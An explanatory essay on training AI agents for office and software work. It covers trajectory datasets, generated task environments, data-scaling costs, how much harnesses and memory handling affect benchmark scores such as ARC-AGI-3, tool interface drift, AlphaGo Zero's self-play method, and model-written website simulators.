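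In April 2026 Meta tried to collect paired data from its own employees' work. Its Model Capability Initiative was to log clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of its US staff, according to memos described in iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. One memo said the aim was to improve models where they struggle, for instance with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that by early June staff could pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta was going to pause the programme while it looked into security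 concerns.

A log of this kind would still lack a statement of what the person was trying to do and a score for whether they managed it, so someone would have to add both. It also wouldn't contain the person's reasons. For example, a bookkeeper who considers a two-euro difference and decides to ignore it would look much the same in the log as one who never noticed it.

### Successful attempts by other models

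A model leaves a complete record of its work on a task, unlike a bookkeeper. A developer can let a strong model attempt a task, score the result, and train another model to take the same actions after the same observations. Each successful trajectory becomes a few dozen paired examples, in which the input is everything the agent had seen so far and the output is its next action. The Tencent and Fudan data set has 16,665 trajectories averaging 32 steps, or about half a million such pairs.

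In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-4.7 attempt each programming task four times. They kept its successful attempts only on tasks it solved once or twice, because tasks it always solved were too easy and tasks it never solved might have been impossible. They hid steps that led to error messages so the student model wouldn't learn them. They also dropped every attempt that used a command able to fetch newer code, which might include the finished fix.

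This supervised method has practical advantages over reinforcement learning. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks. One interviewee said that a single good trajectory is enough for supervised training, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. A founder said that labs trailing the leaders are more interested in the supervised method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

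The main weakness of training a student on a teacher's solutions is that the student mostly learns what the teacher can already do. The selection rule reinforces this by discarding tasks the teacher never solves. A student might combine what it copies into something better than its teacher, but the data lacks the tasks it would need to learn how.

The student also learns behavior specific to the teacher's scaffold. In one experiment by the Tencent and Fudan researchers, one model learned from 8,000 trajectories recorded in the harness Claude Code and another from 8,000 recorded in a different harness, OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks that the researchers ran in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. On a test run in OpenClaw, the second model led by 6.2 points. This complicates the comparison with speech and translation, where end-to-end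 systems learned from transcripts and translations that people had made without the old pipelines. An agent's training data includes part of the hand-written scaffold, and the model trained on it does worse outside that scaffold.

### Tasks that software generates in bulk

Agents need tasks before they can produce successful attempts, and computer code has been the easiest source of tasks. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a programmer who fixes a bug usually submits the fix as a pull request. The pull request often includes a description of the problem and tests, so it provides a task, a correct answer and a way to check other answers. Programmers produce these in their daily work, just as translators produce paired text in theirs.

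Fu and colleagues started from about 572,000 Python pull requests. One model read each project's documentation, another wrote the instructions for a container (a sealed copy of the software with everything it needs to run), and a third wrote the test script. The researchers kept a task if the tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. This took about two weeks on 64 machines and produced 45,320 working containers from 12,800 projects, or about 8% of the pull requests. Some of these tasks were still useless. In one, the description asked for a full identification code but the tests expected only its first seven characters, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. In another, the description already named the file and the text to change. Selection by repeated attempts left about 9,000 environments and 13,000 trajectories.

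Office work has no equivalent of the pull request. The Tencent and Fudan system, WorkForge, builds one in stages:

- Experts write down a workflow, with the sources it needs, the decisions it involves and the product at the end. One example is a teacher who marks a test and groups the pupils' mistakes.
- A model searches the web for real files that fit the workflow and downloads them.
- A model reads the files and lists facts that a program or another model can check.
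- From those facts it writes a task, a hidden solution plan and about 22 scoring criteria.
- GLM 5.3 attempts the task, and the system scores and stores the trajectory.

One developer's method produced 16,665 environments in 40 professional fields, and other developers use similar methods. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes expanding a few dozen hand-made tasks into more than a thousand environments and identifies the supply of good tasks, rather than the model, as the main constraint. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), models wrote local imitations of office software and then wrote tasks for them.

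The table shows the WorkForge results, with two stronger models for comparison. The GDPval column reports the checklist score on 201 of the 220 public tasks, so it does not measure how often experts would prefer the model's work.

| Model | GDPval checklist | APEX mean score | APEX pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 35B, base version | 45.5 | 5.0 | 0.6% |
| The same after WorkForge training | 73.6 | 21.3 | 9.2% |
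| Qwen3.5 27B, already trained as an agent | 79.4 | 25.7 | 12.7% |
| The same after WorkForge training | 82.4 | 29.9 | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2, predecessor of the teacher | 85.2 | 45.7 | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.0 | 58.5 | 42.7% |

The gain is large for the base model, but 3.0 points on GDPval and 4.2 on APEX for the model that had already been through agent training. This suggests that much of what models learn from WorkForge is general agent skill that other training also provides. Both students score well below the teacher's predecessor on APEX. The paper also reports a lead of 38.6 points on GDPval over the best earlier small model with specialised agent training. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the base model was already 10.5 points ahead of that rival before training.

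### What the next gain costs

Fu and colleagues trained two sizes of an older open model on their 13,000 trajectories. The larger one fixed 66.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real Python bugs, and the smaller one 62.4%. They found that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, with no sign of levelling off. In such a relation

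accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂(n)

where n is the amount of training, and every doubling of n adds the same b points. If n stands for data, the next b points cost as much as all the data so far, and the b points after those cost twice that. The whole project cost about $1.47 million, so the next step would cost about another $1.47 million and the one after it $2.9 million.

The evidence for reading n as the amount of data is weak, though, because the number of steps rises both when a model sees more examples and when it repeats the same ones. A more direct test in the same paper added trajectories from an older collection of GitHub tasks. Accuracy changed by −1.0, +0.5, +0.5 and +2.0 points across the four combinations of model and scaffold. These changes are small for a second data set, even if the older tasks were worse.

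The WorkForge experiments varied the number of training trajectories. On Agents' Last Exam, the base model scored 11.4, a version trained on 1,000 trajectories scored about 15.7, and one trained on all 16,665 scored 28.7, a gain of about 3.2 points per doubling. If that trend held, matching Claude Opus 5's score of 48.3 would take more than a million trajectories. It probably wouldn't hold that long, since the examples come from a teacher model whose predecessor scored 47.9. Selecting better trajectories seems more efficient than adding more. Training on 1,000 that did well on a mix of program checks and a model's judgement raised the score to 22.1, about what the trend predicts for 4,000 unselected ones.

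*WorkFactory* (2026) used many more tasks, 110,000 generated office tasks in all, to train a similar Qwen model. The model's GDPval rating on Elo, the rating system used in chess, rose from 879 to 1565. The first 5,000 tasks added 447 points, and by 30,000 tasks the model had made 88% of its total gain. The last 35,000 tasks added 13 points, which would raise the chance of beating an evenly matched opponent from 50% to about 52%. The gain per doubling of tasks was therefore shrinking, which is worse than the logarithmic trend, where it stays constant. WorkForge stopped at a number of tasks where WorkFactory's ratings were still rising, so the two results may well agree.

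The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task separately, for three small models on mathematics and code. The paper fitted a power law like the one Baidu found in speech and translation, with a separate exponent for each of these quantities. The exponent was largest for environments, about 0.15 lower for tasks and another 0.15 lower for repeated attempts. A tenfold increase in environments therefore divides the removable error by a factor about 1.4 times as large as a tenfold increase in tasks does. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped. An agent that practises on a hundred firms' accounts should learn more than one that does a hundred jobs for the same firm. WorkFactory's curve may have flattened because one generator produces tasks with too much in common,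 but nobody has tested that.

In agent training, environments are the expensive part to vary. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though complex software tasks can, rarely, cost $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The daVinci-Env project spent about $20 to build each container and about $160 in all for each environment that survived selection. Its costs were probably lower largely because it used pull requests, which came with free human answers.

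Spending on tasks is growing quickly. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Agents could have as many paid-for examples as vision had in the 2012 ImageNet contest, but at a much higher price per example.

Quality control is apparently a tighter limit than money. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck", and that finding experts is easier than managing them. A laboratory researcher asked how anyone can be sure that the contractors aren't using language models to write the tasks. Training on a bad task also wastes money, since the startup Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning.

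### Whether generated tasks inherit their writers' gaps

A model that writes an invoice task will include the mismatches it can think of, and a model of the same family can probably think of them too. WorkForge tested part of this by having a model invent the files for the same workflows instead of downloading them. The real workspaces had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types as the invented ones. Real files also contain problems that no one planned. In a finance task, one file had annual returns directly below the monthly ones, and others used −99.99 to mark a missing value. The model writing the task first assumed that all the international series began in July 1990, and the check against the files corrected it.

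Real files solve only half of the problem, because a model still chooses the questions and writes the scoring criteria. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) argue that most synthetic data misses the skills a particular model lacks. They had a model compare an agent's successful and failed trajectories, list the skills missing mainly from the failures, and build a small practice environment for each skill. Training in these environments raised the agent's pass rate by 15.3 points on a customer-service test, to 48.2%, and by 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, to 41%, with less than a quarter of the attempts that ordinary reinforcement learning used. The method finds gaps that a task writer would not have thought of, but it needs scored attempts at the target job, which are hard to get for invoices. *MintAct* (2026) instead chose what to practise from records of how people use software.

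*Agent World Model* (2026) warns that its 1,000 generated environments may not fully reflect real situations. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), notes that web pages written by models can respond to actions in ways no real site would, which teaches agents habits that fail elsewhere. Both problems are plausible, but neither paper measures how much damage they do.

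Some studies do measure transfer. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared an agent trained on generated websites that had passed automatic checks with one trained on unchecked sites. The agent trained on checked sites scored 16.5 and 14.2 points higher on two outside tests whose sites resembled the training sites, and 6.2 points higher on a third whose sites resembled them less. This shows the value of checking more than the value of generated sites, and all three outside tests are also simulations. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that training on purpose-built imitations of four public websites, including Apple's and GitHub's, improved performance on the live sites, and concludes that the imitations were reasonably faithful.

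Fu and colleagues' models also improved on tests unrelated to software repair, gaining up to 12 points in mathematics. They were compared with base models, which have not been trained to answer questions, so part of that gain could come from learning to finish an answer properly. The WorkForge gains are better evidence for professional work, because people wrote the GDPval and APEX tasks and a model trained on machine-written tasks improved on both.

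None of these studies tested an agent in a firm before and after the training. WorkForge depends on files that anyone can download, which rules out most companies' accounts, and its developers acknowledge that it suits proprietary or sensitive fields less well. GDPval requests include the full context, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance drops when a request gives less of it, and a request like the office manager's gives very little.

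## Fixed inputs and outputs, and tools that vary

A speech recogniser takes in a waveform and puts out text, both in training and when somebody dictates a message. A translation system turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another, and a Go program turns a board position into a move. The older pipelines had the same inputs and outputs, which made them easier to replace. Researchers could swap the phoneme stage and the dictionary for one network without changing the format of the audio or the transcript, then compare the old and new systems' error rates on the same recordings.

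These systems were also given all their input. A recording contains everything the recogniser will get, and both Go players can see every stone on the board. But a fixed interface determines only the form of the input. The translation system trained on medical text could accept a paragraph of law without any change to its design, but translated it badly.

In the invoice task, even the form of the inputs and outputs isn't fixed. One firm keeps its accounts in a desktop program and another in a web service. Some suppliers attach PDFs and others type the total into an email. A software update may move the payments menu or rename a column in the export. The agent also sees only one screen or one reply at a time, so most of the relevant information stays hidden until it looks for it. An agent that reads every invoice perfectly can still fail if it never opens the folder of credit notes.

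Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, a test of agents whose tools change, describe the agent's choice at step t as

a_t ∼ π_θ(· | h_t), with a_t ∈ A^(v)

Here h_t is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and A^(v) is the set of actions that version v of the software allows. In Go, the current position is almost as useful as the whole history, and the rules have only one version. The invoice agent needs the history, and v changes whenever the firm updates its software.

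### Attempts at one interface for all software

With *Universe* (2016), OpenAI tried to give agents a single way to use any program. An agent received the pixels on the screen and sent keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. The first release covered more than 1,000 games, websites and other programs. OpenAI could add almost any existing program, because the agent needed no access to the program's source code. In 2017, researchers from Stanford and OpenAI applied the idea to web pages in *World of Bits*. They built 100 small tasks, such as picking a date from a calendar, and stored the traffic of real websites so that a page would look the same on every attempt.

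Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI expected Universe to lead to fundamental advances, according to MIT Technology Review. But neither platform produced an agent that could use an unfamiliar program, and OpenAI moved on to a collection of old console games. These agents had inputs and outputs as fixed as a speech recogniser's, so fixed inputs and outputs can't have been enough. The agents probably mainly lacked the knowledge that pretraining later supplied, for example that a button marked "Submit" sends the form. Once models had that knowledge, developers returned to building agents that operate programs through the screen.

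Agents now mostly reach software in one of three ways.

| Interface | What the model receives | What the model sends | What still varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen, keyboard and mouse | A picture of the screen | Clicks and keystrokes | Layout, menus, the effect of each button, anything off the screen |
| Text terminal | Printed text | Typed commands | Installed programs, their options, file formats |
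| Model Context Protocol | A list of tools with descriptions, then their replies | The name of a tool and its arguments | Which tools exist, their names, what they do, how well the descriptions fit |

The screen gives an agent one interface to every program that people use, but a program's appearance can change at any time. The browser agents in *Fara-1.5* take in pixels and output actions, much like those in Universe. *Fara-1.5* reports that tasks on live websites go out of date as the sites change, and that many tasks require a login.

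Developers can also give an agent a web page as text, either as the page's code or as an outline of its buttons and fields. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this text often contains thousands of word fragments, although a typical click changes only a few elements. Someone has to decide how much of the text the model sees.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. An accounting service that supports it sends the model a list of its tools and the required format for each request, and the model calls a tool by name. Developers no longer need a separate connector for each pair of model and program. However, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) points out that a shared protocol doesn't amount to a harness that works across tasks. One accounting service might offer a tool that lists unpaid invoices, while another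 offers only a general search. The protocol is also still changing, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) counts this as a separate source of breakage, along with model upgrades and changes to outside services.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest evidence on how much a model's surroundings matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that at each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and replies with one action, which is pressing one of up to five keys, undoing or clicking a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The input and output format is nearly as fixed as in Go, but every game has new rules.

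The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the baseline and a is the model's count. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 100, it gets 1% for the level. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the model's visible replies, including any notes the model writes, but drops its private reasoning after each action. When the record grows past 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and to replace a long history with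 a summary, a step called compaction. Neither harness contains hints about the games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is wide at every setting. The Adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. That is a guess, and ARC Prize's testing policy is to use single runs rather than averages.

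The gap shows that a score on this benchmark depends on both the model and the harness. The Adapter contains no information about the games, so the gap doesn't show that it solved them for Astra. Other harnesses are designed around particular games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build some using three of the public games, then ran them on the rest. One such harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

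The gap also doesn't measure progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison sets Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

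In July, before Astra, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with a sixth of the output text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. After Astra, it decided to publish both kinds of score.

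Neither organisation reported separately what each setting contributed. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to find out with another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He ran it on four of the games with four versions of the harness, changing roughly one feature at a time.

| Old turns | Prompt invites the model to carry notes forward | Private reasoning | Mean score |
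| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Kept | 71.8 |

Summaries and a one-sentence invitation to take notes recovered most of the gap without any stored reasoning. Lencevicius acknowledges that the numbers are shaky. Each cell uses one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard version on the same game scored 58 and 18. Replacing one game's counted run with an earlier one reduces the share of the gap due to keeping the reasoning from 57% to 35%. He also picked games where the published gap was large. The results suggest that dropping old turns was a large part of the problem, but they don't settle how valuable stored reasoning is.

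Harnesses also affect results outside puzzle games. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, including software repair, terminal work and long office-like workflows. OpenCode did best on average, but the best harness varied with the model and the benchmark. Someone who picks a harness by its average rank may therefore get the wrong one for their model.

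### When the tools change

Tool changes are harder to study than harnesses, because someone has to produce the changes. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, altered tools without changing what the tools did. They added outdated examples to the descriptions, renamed fields and added similar-looking tools. They tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 500 requests from two benchmarks, and the changes broke 67 answers that had been correct before.

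On the benchmark where the three kinds of change were tested separately, look-alike tools caused most of the drop in performance, while new field names and stale descriptions caused less. For the invoice agent, a renamed column may matter less than a second tool that is also described as fetching invoices.

A short program recovered 52 of the 67 answers by checking each request against the tool's current definition, sending the model a list of the errors and asking for a correction. Asking the model to try again without the list barely helped. The repair worked because 65 of the 67 broken requests were visibly invalid. Some changes don't make requests invalid. If an update makes the "amount" column exclude tax, for example, every request still works but every reconciliation is wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a study by Kraishan, who planted faults in tools' replies and found that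 agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues invented their changes, so they compared them with 11 real ones from the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six matched, three were similar, and two were larger restructurings that their method doesn't cover. Qiao and colleagues did cover restructuring. They had a model rename, split and merge the tools of simulated services in 42 fields to produce six successive versions, and checked each time that every task was still possible. Some old tools were removed, while others stayed alongside their replacements. The 1,588 tasks require the agent to get details from a simulated user, and an attempt succeeds if the database ends up with all the required changes.

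The best system, GPT-5.5 inside OpenAI's harness Codex, completed 42.3% of tasks. The same model without Codex completed 31.7%. The Codex version found 90% of the tools it needed, but four fifths of the tools it retrieved were irrelevant. The low score can't all be due to changes to the tools, since a large catalogue with overlapping tools and poor descriptions is hard to use even if it never changes.

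Methods that let an agent write down procedures that worked and reuse them give a better measure of the effect of change. They raised success at first, but the benefit didn't hold up consistently as the tools changed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that stored examples of how to call a service become wrong once its interface changes, and that few systems record which version an example belongs to. Qiao and colleagues' own remedy, Steward, tracks which procedures depend on which tools and revises only the affected ones. It kept success higher across the versions.

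The error checker and Steward are both scaffolds that handle changes made after training has finished. Speech, translation and Go had no comparable problem, because English spelling and the rules of Go don't change every few months. Training could still reduce the need for such scaffolds. An agent that has practised on many different programs may learn to reread the documentation when a request fails, which fits the finding that adding environments helps more than adding tasks. It's less clear that practice would help with the silent tax change, since it doesn't make any request fail.

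### Memory as interface or as scaffold

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show the model the same grid and accept the same actions, so the 37-point gap between Astra's best scores comes from what the model retains of its own history. Whether the gap reflects a mismatched interface or a missing scaffold depends on whether memory counts as part of the interface or the scaffold.

In OpenAI's account, memory is part of the interface. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the record and with summaries when the record gets too long, and ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way. A harness that discards the reasoning gives the model a form of input it didn't train on. Other developers also try to keep training and use alike. *Fara-1.5* replaced a team of cooperating agents with a single agent to generate training examples, partly because the trained model would work alone. It also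 stopped this agent from jumping straight to a result with a complicated web address, since the smaller model being trained would struggle to copy that.

ARC Prize treats memory as a skill. It thinks a future general AI should manage with the Standard harness and decide for itself what to write down, so any code that does this for the model is a scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will move into the models. It cites step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into its model o1. The improvement from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% fits this view, because the Standard harness gave both models the same minimal support. Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record which cell to click to turn a piece.

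The evidence fits a sequence better than either answer alone. Context management starts as hand-written code. When a provider trains a model together with that code, the code becomes part of the model's interface, and removing it hurts performance. Some of the work then moves into the model, which learns to write useful notes and summaries, while ordinary software still controls when to summarise and what to send back. Learning therefore takes over part of context management, but each provider ends up with its own interface. Speech laboratories all used the same kind of input, the waveform, whereas a model trained on one provider's memory format may do worse in another's harness, as happened with the training data from Claude Code and OpenClaw.

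Zhang and colleagues want developers to train models to use many harnesses as a general skill, which would reduce this dependence. Models could also write their own harnesses. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3 in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, giving models five practice games and two rounds of revision. The 27 resulting series of harnesses scored from zero to nearly perfect, and scores improved more on the practice games than on new ones.

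For office work, it may matter more whether the agent can look things up again. Lencevicius tested this with short artificial tasks in which the agent needed a fact it had seen much earlier. When the harness had dropped the fact but the agent could look it up, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna succeeded every time, though it took extra steps. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, slightly below the 10% it would get by guessing. Inviting it to take notes raised this to 28.5%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't.

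Most of the invoice task is in the favourable category. An agent that forgets a total can open the invoice again, and one that forgets a payment can check the bank statement. But it can't look up the manager's remark on Monday that two euros don't matter unless somebody wrote it down. If the agent saves such decisions in a file, it can look them up later, and the choice of harness matters much less.

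## Exact simulators for games and imperfect copies of software

A short program can apply the rules of Go, give the exact position after any legal move, and return to any earlier position with very little computation. For the invoice agent to practise in the same way, a developer would have to restore the accounts, the mailbox and the suppliers to an earlier state and let the agent try something else.

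Speech recognition, translation and vision needed no simulator because each training example already contained the correct output. Go has no list of correct moves. DeepMind first used human games as a rough substitute, then trained AlphaGo Zero without them, so it had to produce its own training targets.

### One result, a target for every move

The only feedback a learner gets from the outcome of a game of Go is who won. A game can last a couple of hundred moves, and the loser may have played most of them well. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero received a separate correction at every move.

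Its neural network takes in a board position and the moves leading up to it. It puts out a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a number v that estimates whether the player to move will win, with 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Before each move, the program runs a search:

1. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of possible continuations. At each point the program picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations that went through that move. U is a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
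2. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once and supplies p and v.
3. The program works v into the average Q of every move on the path and adds one to each of those moves' visit counts.
4. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a game it chooses at random in proportion to the visit counts, and after that it plays the most visited move.

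The bonus is

U = k · P · √N_all / (1 + N)

where P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, N_all is the number that have tried any move from that position, and k is a constant. A move the network rates highly gets attention early. Later simulations go mostly to the moves whose continuations have turned out well.

When the game ends, the program counts the score by the rules. It then stores three things for every position in the game: the position, the shares of visits π that the search gave to each move, and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the network to reduce

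l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the result and the estimate. The second compares the network's move probabilities with the visit shares and is smallest when the two match. The third discourages large parameters, which makes memorising harder. In it, θ stands for all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001).

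Suppose the network gives a corner move a probability of 20% and a capture 80%, with v = 0.2. The search then visits the corner move 1,200 times and the capture 400 times, so π is 75% and 25%. If the player goes on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term is 1.26, and would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training will therefore lower the network's estimate of this position and raise the probability of the corner move, even though the player lost. The move target comes from the search, and the result of the game affects it only later, by improving the estimates v that the search uses.

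The search usually picks stronger moves than the network's first guess, so training the network to copy the search improves the guess, and the next search starts from a better one. Even the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first guess. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

The three-day training run generated 4.9 million games, or about a billion positions and 1.6 trillion simulations at roughly 200 moves a game. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, the program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had started from human games and hand-made features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone.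 It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of its own training.

Self-play also kept the practice at the right difficulty, since the program always faced an opponent as good as itself. A new version of the network began generating the games only if it beat the current version in more than 55% of 400 games.

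All of this relied on knowing the rules exactly. AlphaGo Zero used them to work out every simulated position and to score every game. The only other knowledge of Go built into it was the shape of the board and the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Silver and colleagues note that their approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game.

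### Containers and copied websites

Among agent tasks, coding comes closest to having such a simulator. A container with a code repository holds the real software, so a program behaves there much as it would on a programmer's machine, and a developer can start a fresh copy for every attempt. Because preparing a repository costs little, each coding environment usually contains a single task, whereas one copied application might support hundreds, according to Barber and Denain. However, the container leaves out the rest of a programmer's work. One founder they interviewed had seen demand move from tasks that only require passing tests towards environments that include GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor.

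A developer can't put most office software in a container, because the vendor runs it on its own servers. The live product is also poorly suited to training, because nobody can reset it after each attempt and the agent would place real orders. Some owners also refuse to allow it. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Developers therefore build copies. Barber and Denain describe one of Airbnb, in which the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and one of the Bloomberg terminal, in which it has to calculate the growth rates of a list of companies.

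The price depends on how faithful the copy is. Barber and Denain cite a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of their interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, those prices come to about $67 and $1,000 per task, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The invoice job needs at least an accounting program, a mailbox and a bank. Three copies at the Slack price would cost $900,000, although a developer could reuse them by filling them with the records of many invented firms.

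The companies that make the software know its odd cases best, and several have partnerships with AI laboratories, such as Shopify and Stripe with OpenAI. Barber and Denain think such companies probably often help build environments, but they don't know the details of the deals. Many other copies are bad. One laboratory researcher told them that everyone will "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they have a model write it without checking the result carefully.

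### How often model-written websites work

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* tested 500 such copies, all websites written by a language model. Each had 15 to 30 pages, and together they included 6,842 tasks in six fields, among them banking, healthcare and online shopping. For each task, a program searched for a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that reached the goal. It found one for only 48.6% of the tasks. The rest were impossible for any agent, for example because a form had no working submit button. The average site had 12.4 defects.

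The researchers then checked and repaired the sites automatically. Ordinary code looked for broken links and invalid database fields. Four copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions, looked for faults in the page structure, implausible content, contradictions between pages, and tasks that nobody could complete. The system fixed the most damaging faults first and checked again, with little left to gain after three or four rounds. This took an average of 18 minutes per site and left 94.8% of the tasks possible. People's success at the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%, which is reassuring because it doesn't depend on the researchers' own search program. The two measures don't always agree, though. Ordinary code alone raised the share of possible tasks slightly, to 53.2%, but people's success fell to 27.2%.

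To see how checking affected learning, the researchers trained a small network of under 10 million parameters on 350 of the sites and tested it on 75 others that shared no page templates or goals with them. The network completed 58.7% of the test tasks with full checking and 38.5% without the check for impossible tasks. The researchers also put single faults back into repaired sites. Errors in content, such as a malformed date, were the most common faults in the raw sites but often did little harm to learning. Missing buttons and unreachable forms did the most harm. When a task is impossible, every attempt counts as a failure, even if the network did everything right.

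A copied site can also provide something like Go's signal for every move, because the developer can see its whole database. The researchers broke each goal into conditions that a program could check, such as whether the agent had opened the right page or created the right record. The score for each step was

r = D + α(Ψ′ − Ψ) − γε − η

D is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise. Ψ and Ψ′ are the weighted shares of the conditions that hold before and after the step, and ε is 1 if the step attempts a change that the site rejects. The constants were α = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and η = 0.01, where η is a small penalty for each step. If a payment task has three equally weighted conditions and one step satisfies one of them, the agent immediately gets 0.5 × ⅓ − 0.01, or about 0.16. When the researchers rewarded only the final outcome, success on the test sites fell from 58.7% to 42.6%.

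These conditions are closer to a scaffold than AlphaGo Zero's targets were, because they come from someone's idea of how a task should go. They also work only for goals that can be checked against a database, so they can't be used to judge whether a letter is tactful.

The study doesn't show how much checking helps large models. Its network began with no knowledge of websites, while a pretrained model that fails to find a submit button might be less likely to learn the wrong thing from the failure. The gains on outside tests also started from a low level. On tasks from WebArena, a standard set of simulated websites, checking the training sites raised success from 12.4% to 18.6%.

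### Models that play the software or the customer

Instead of writing the software, a developer can also have a language model generate the result of each click. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* compares four ways of running the same sites, scoring each by how closely the site's state matched a reference run. It also reports how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each one used.

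| What the language model does | Match with the reference run | Tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decides the result of every action | 97.1% | 22,400 |
| Writes changes to the database, which code then checks | 96.3% | 3,900 |
| Writes changes to the database, unchecked | 88.2% | 3,600 |
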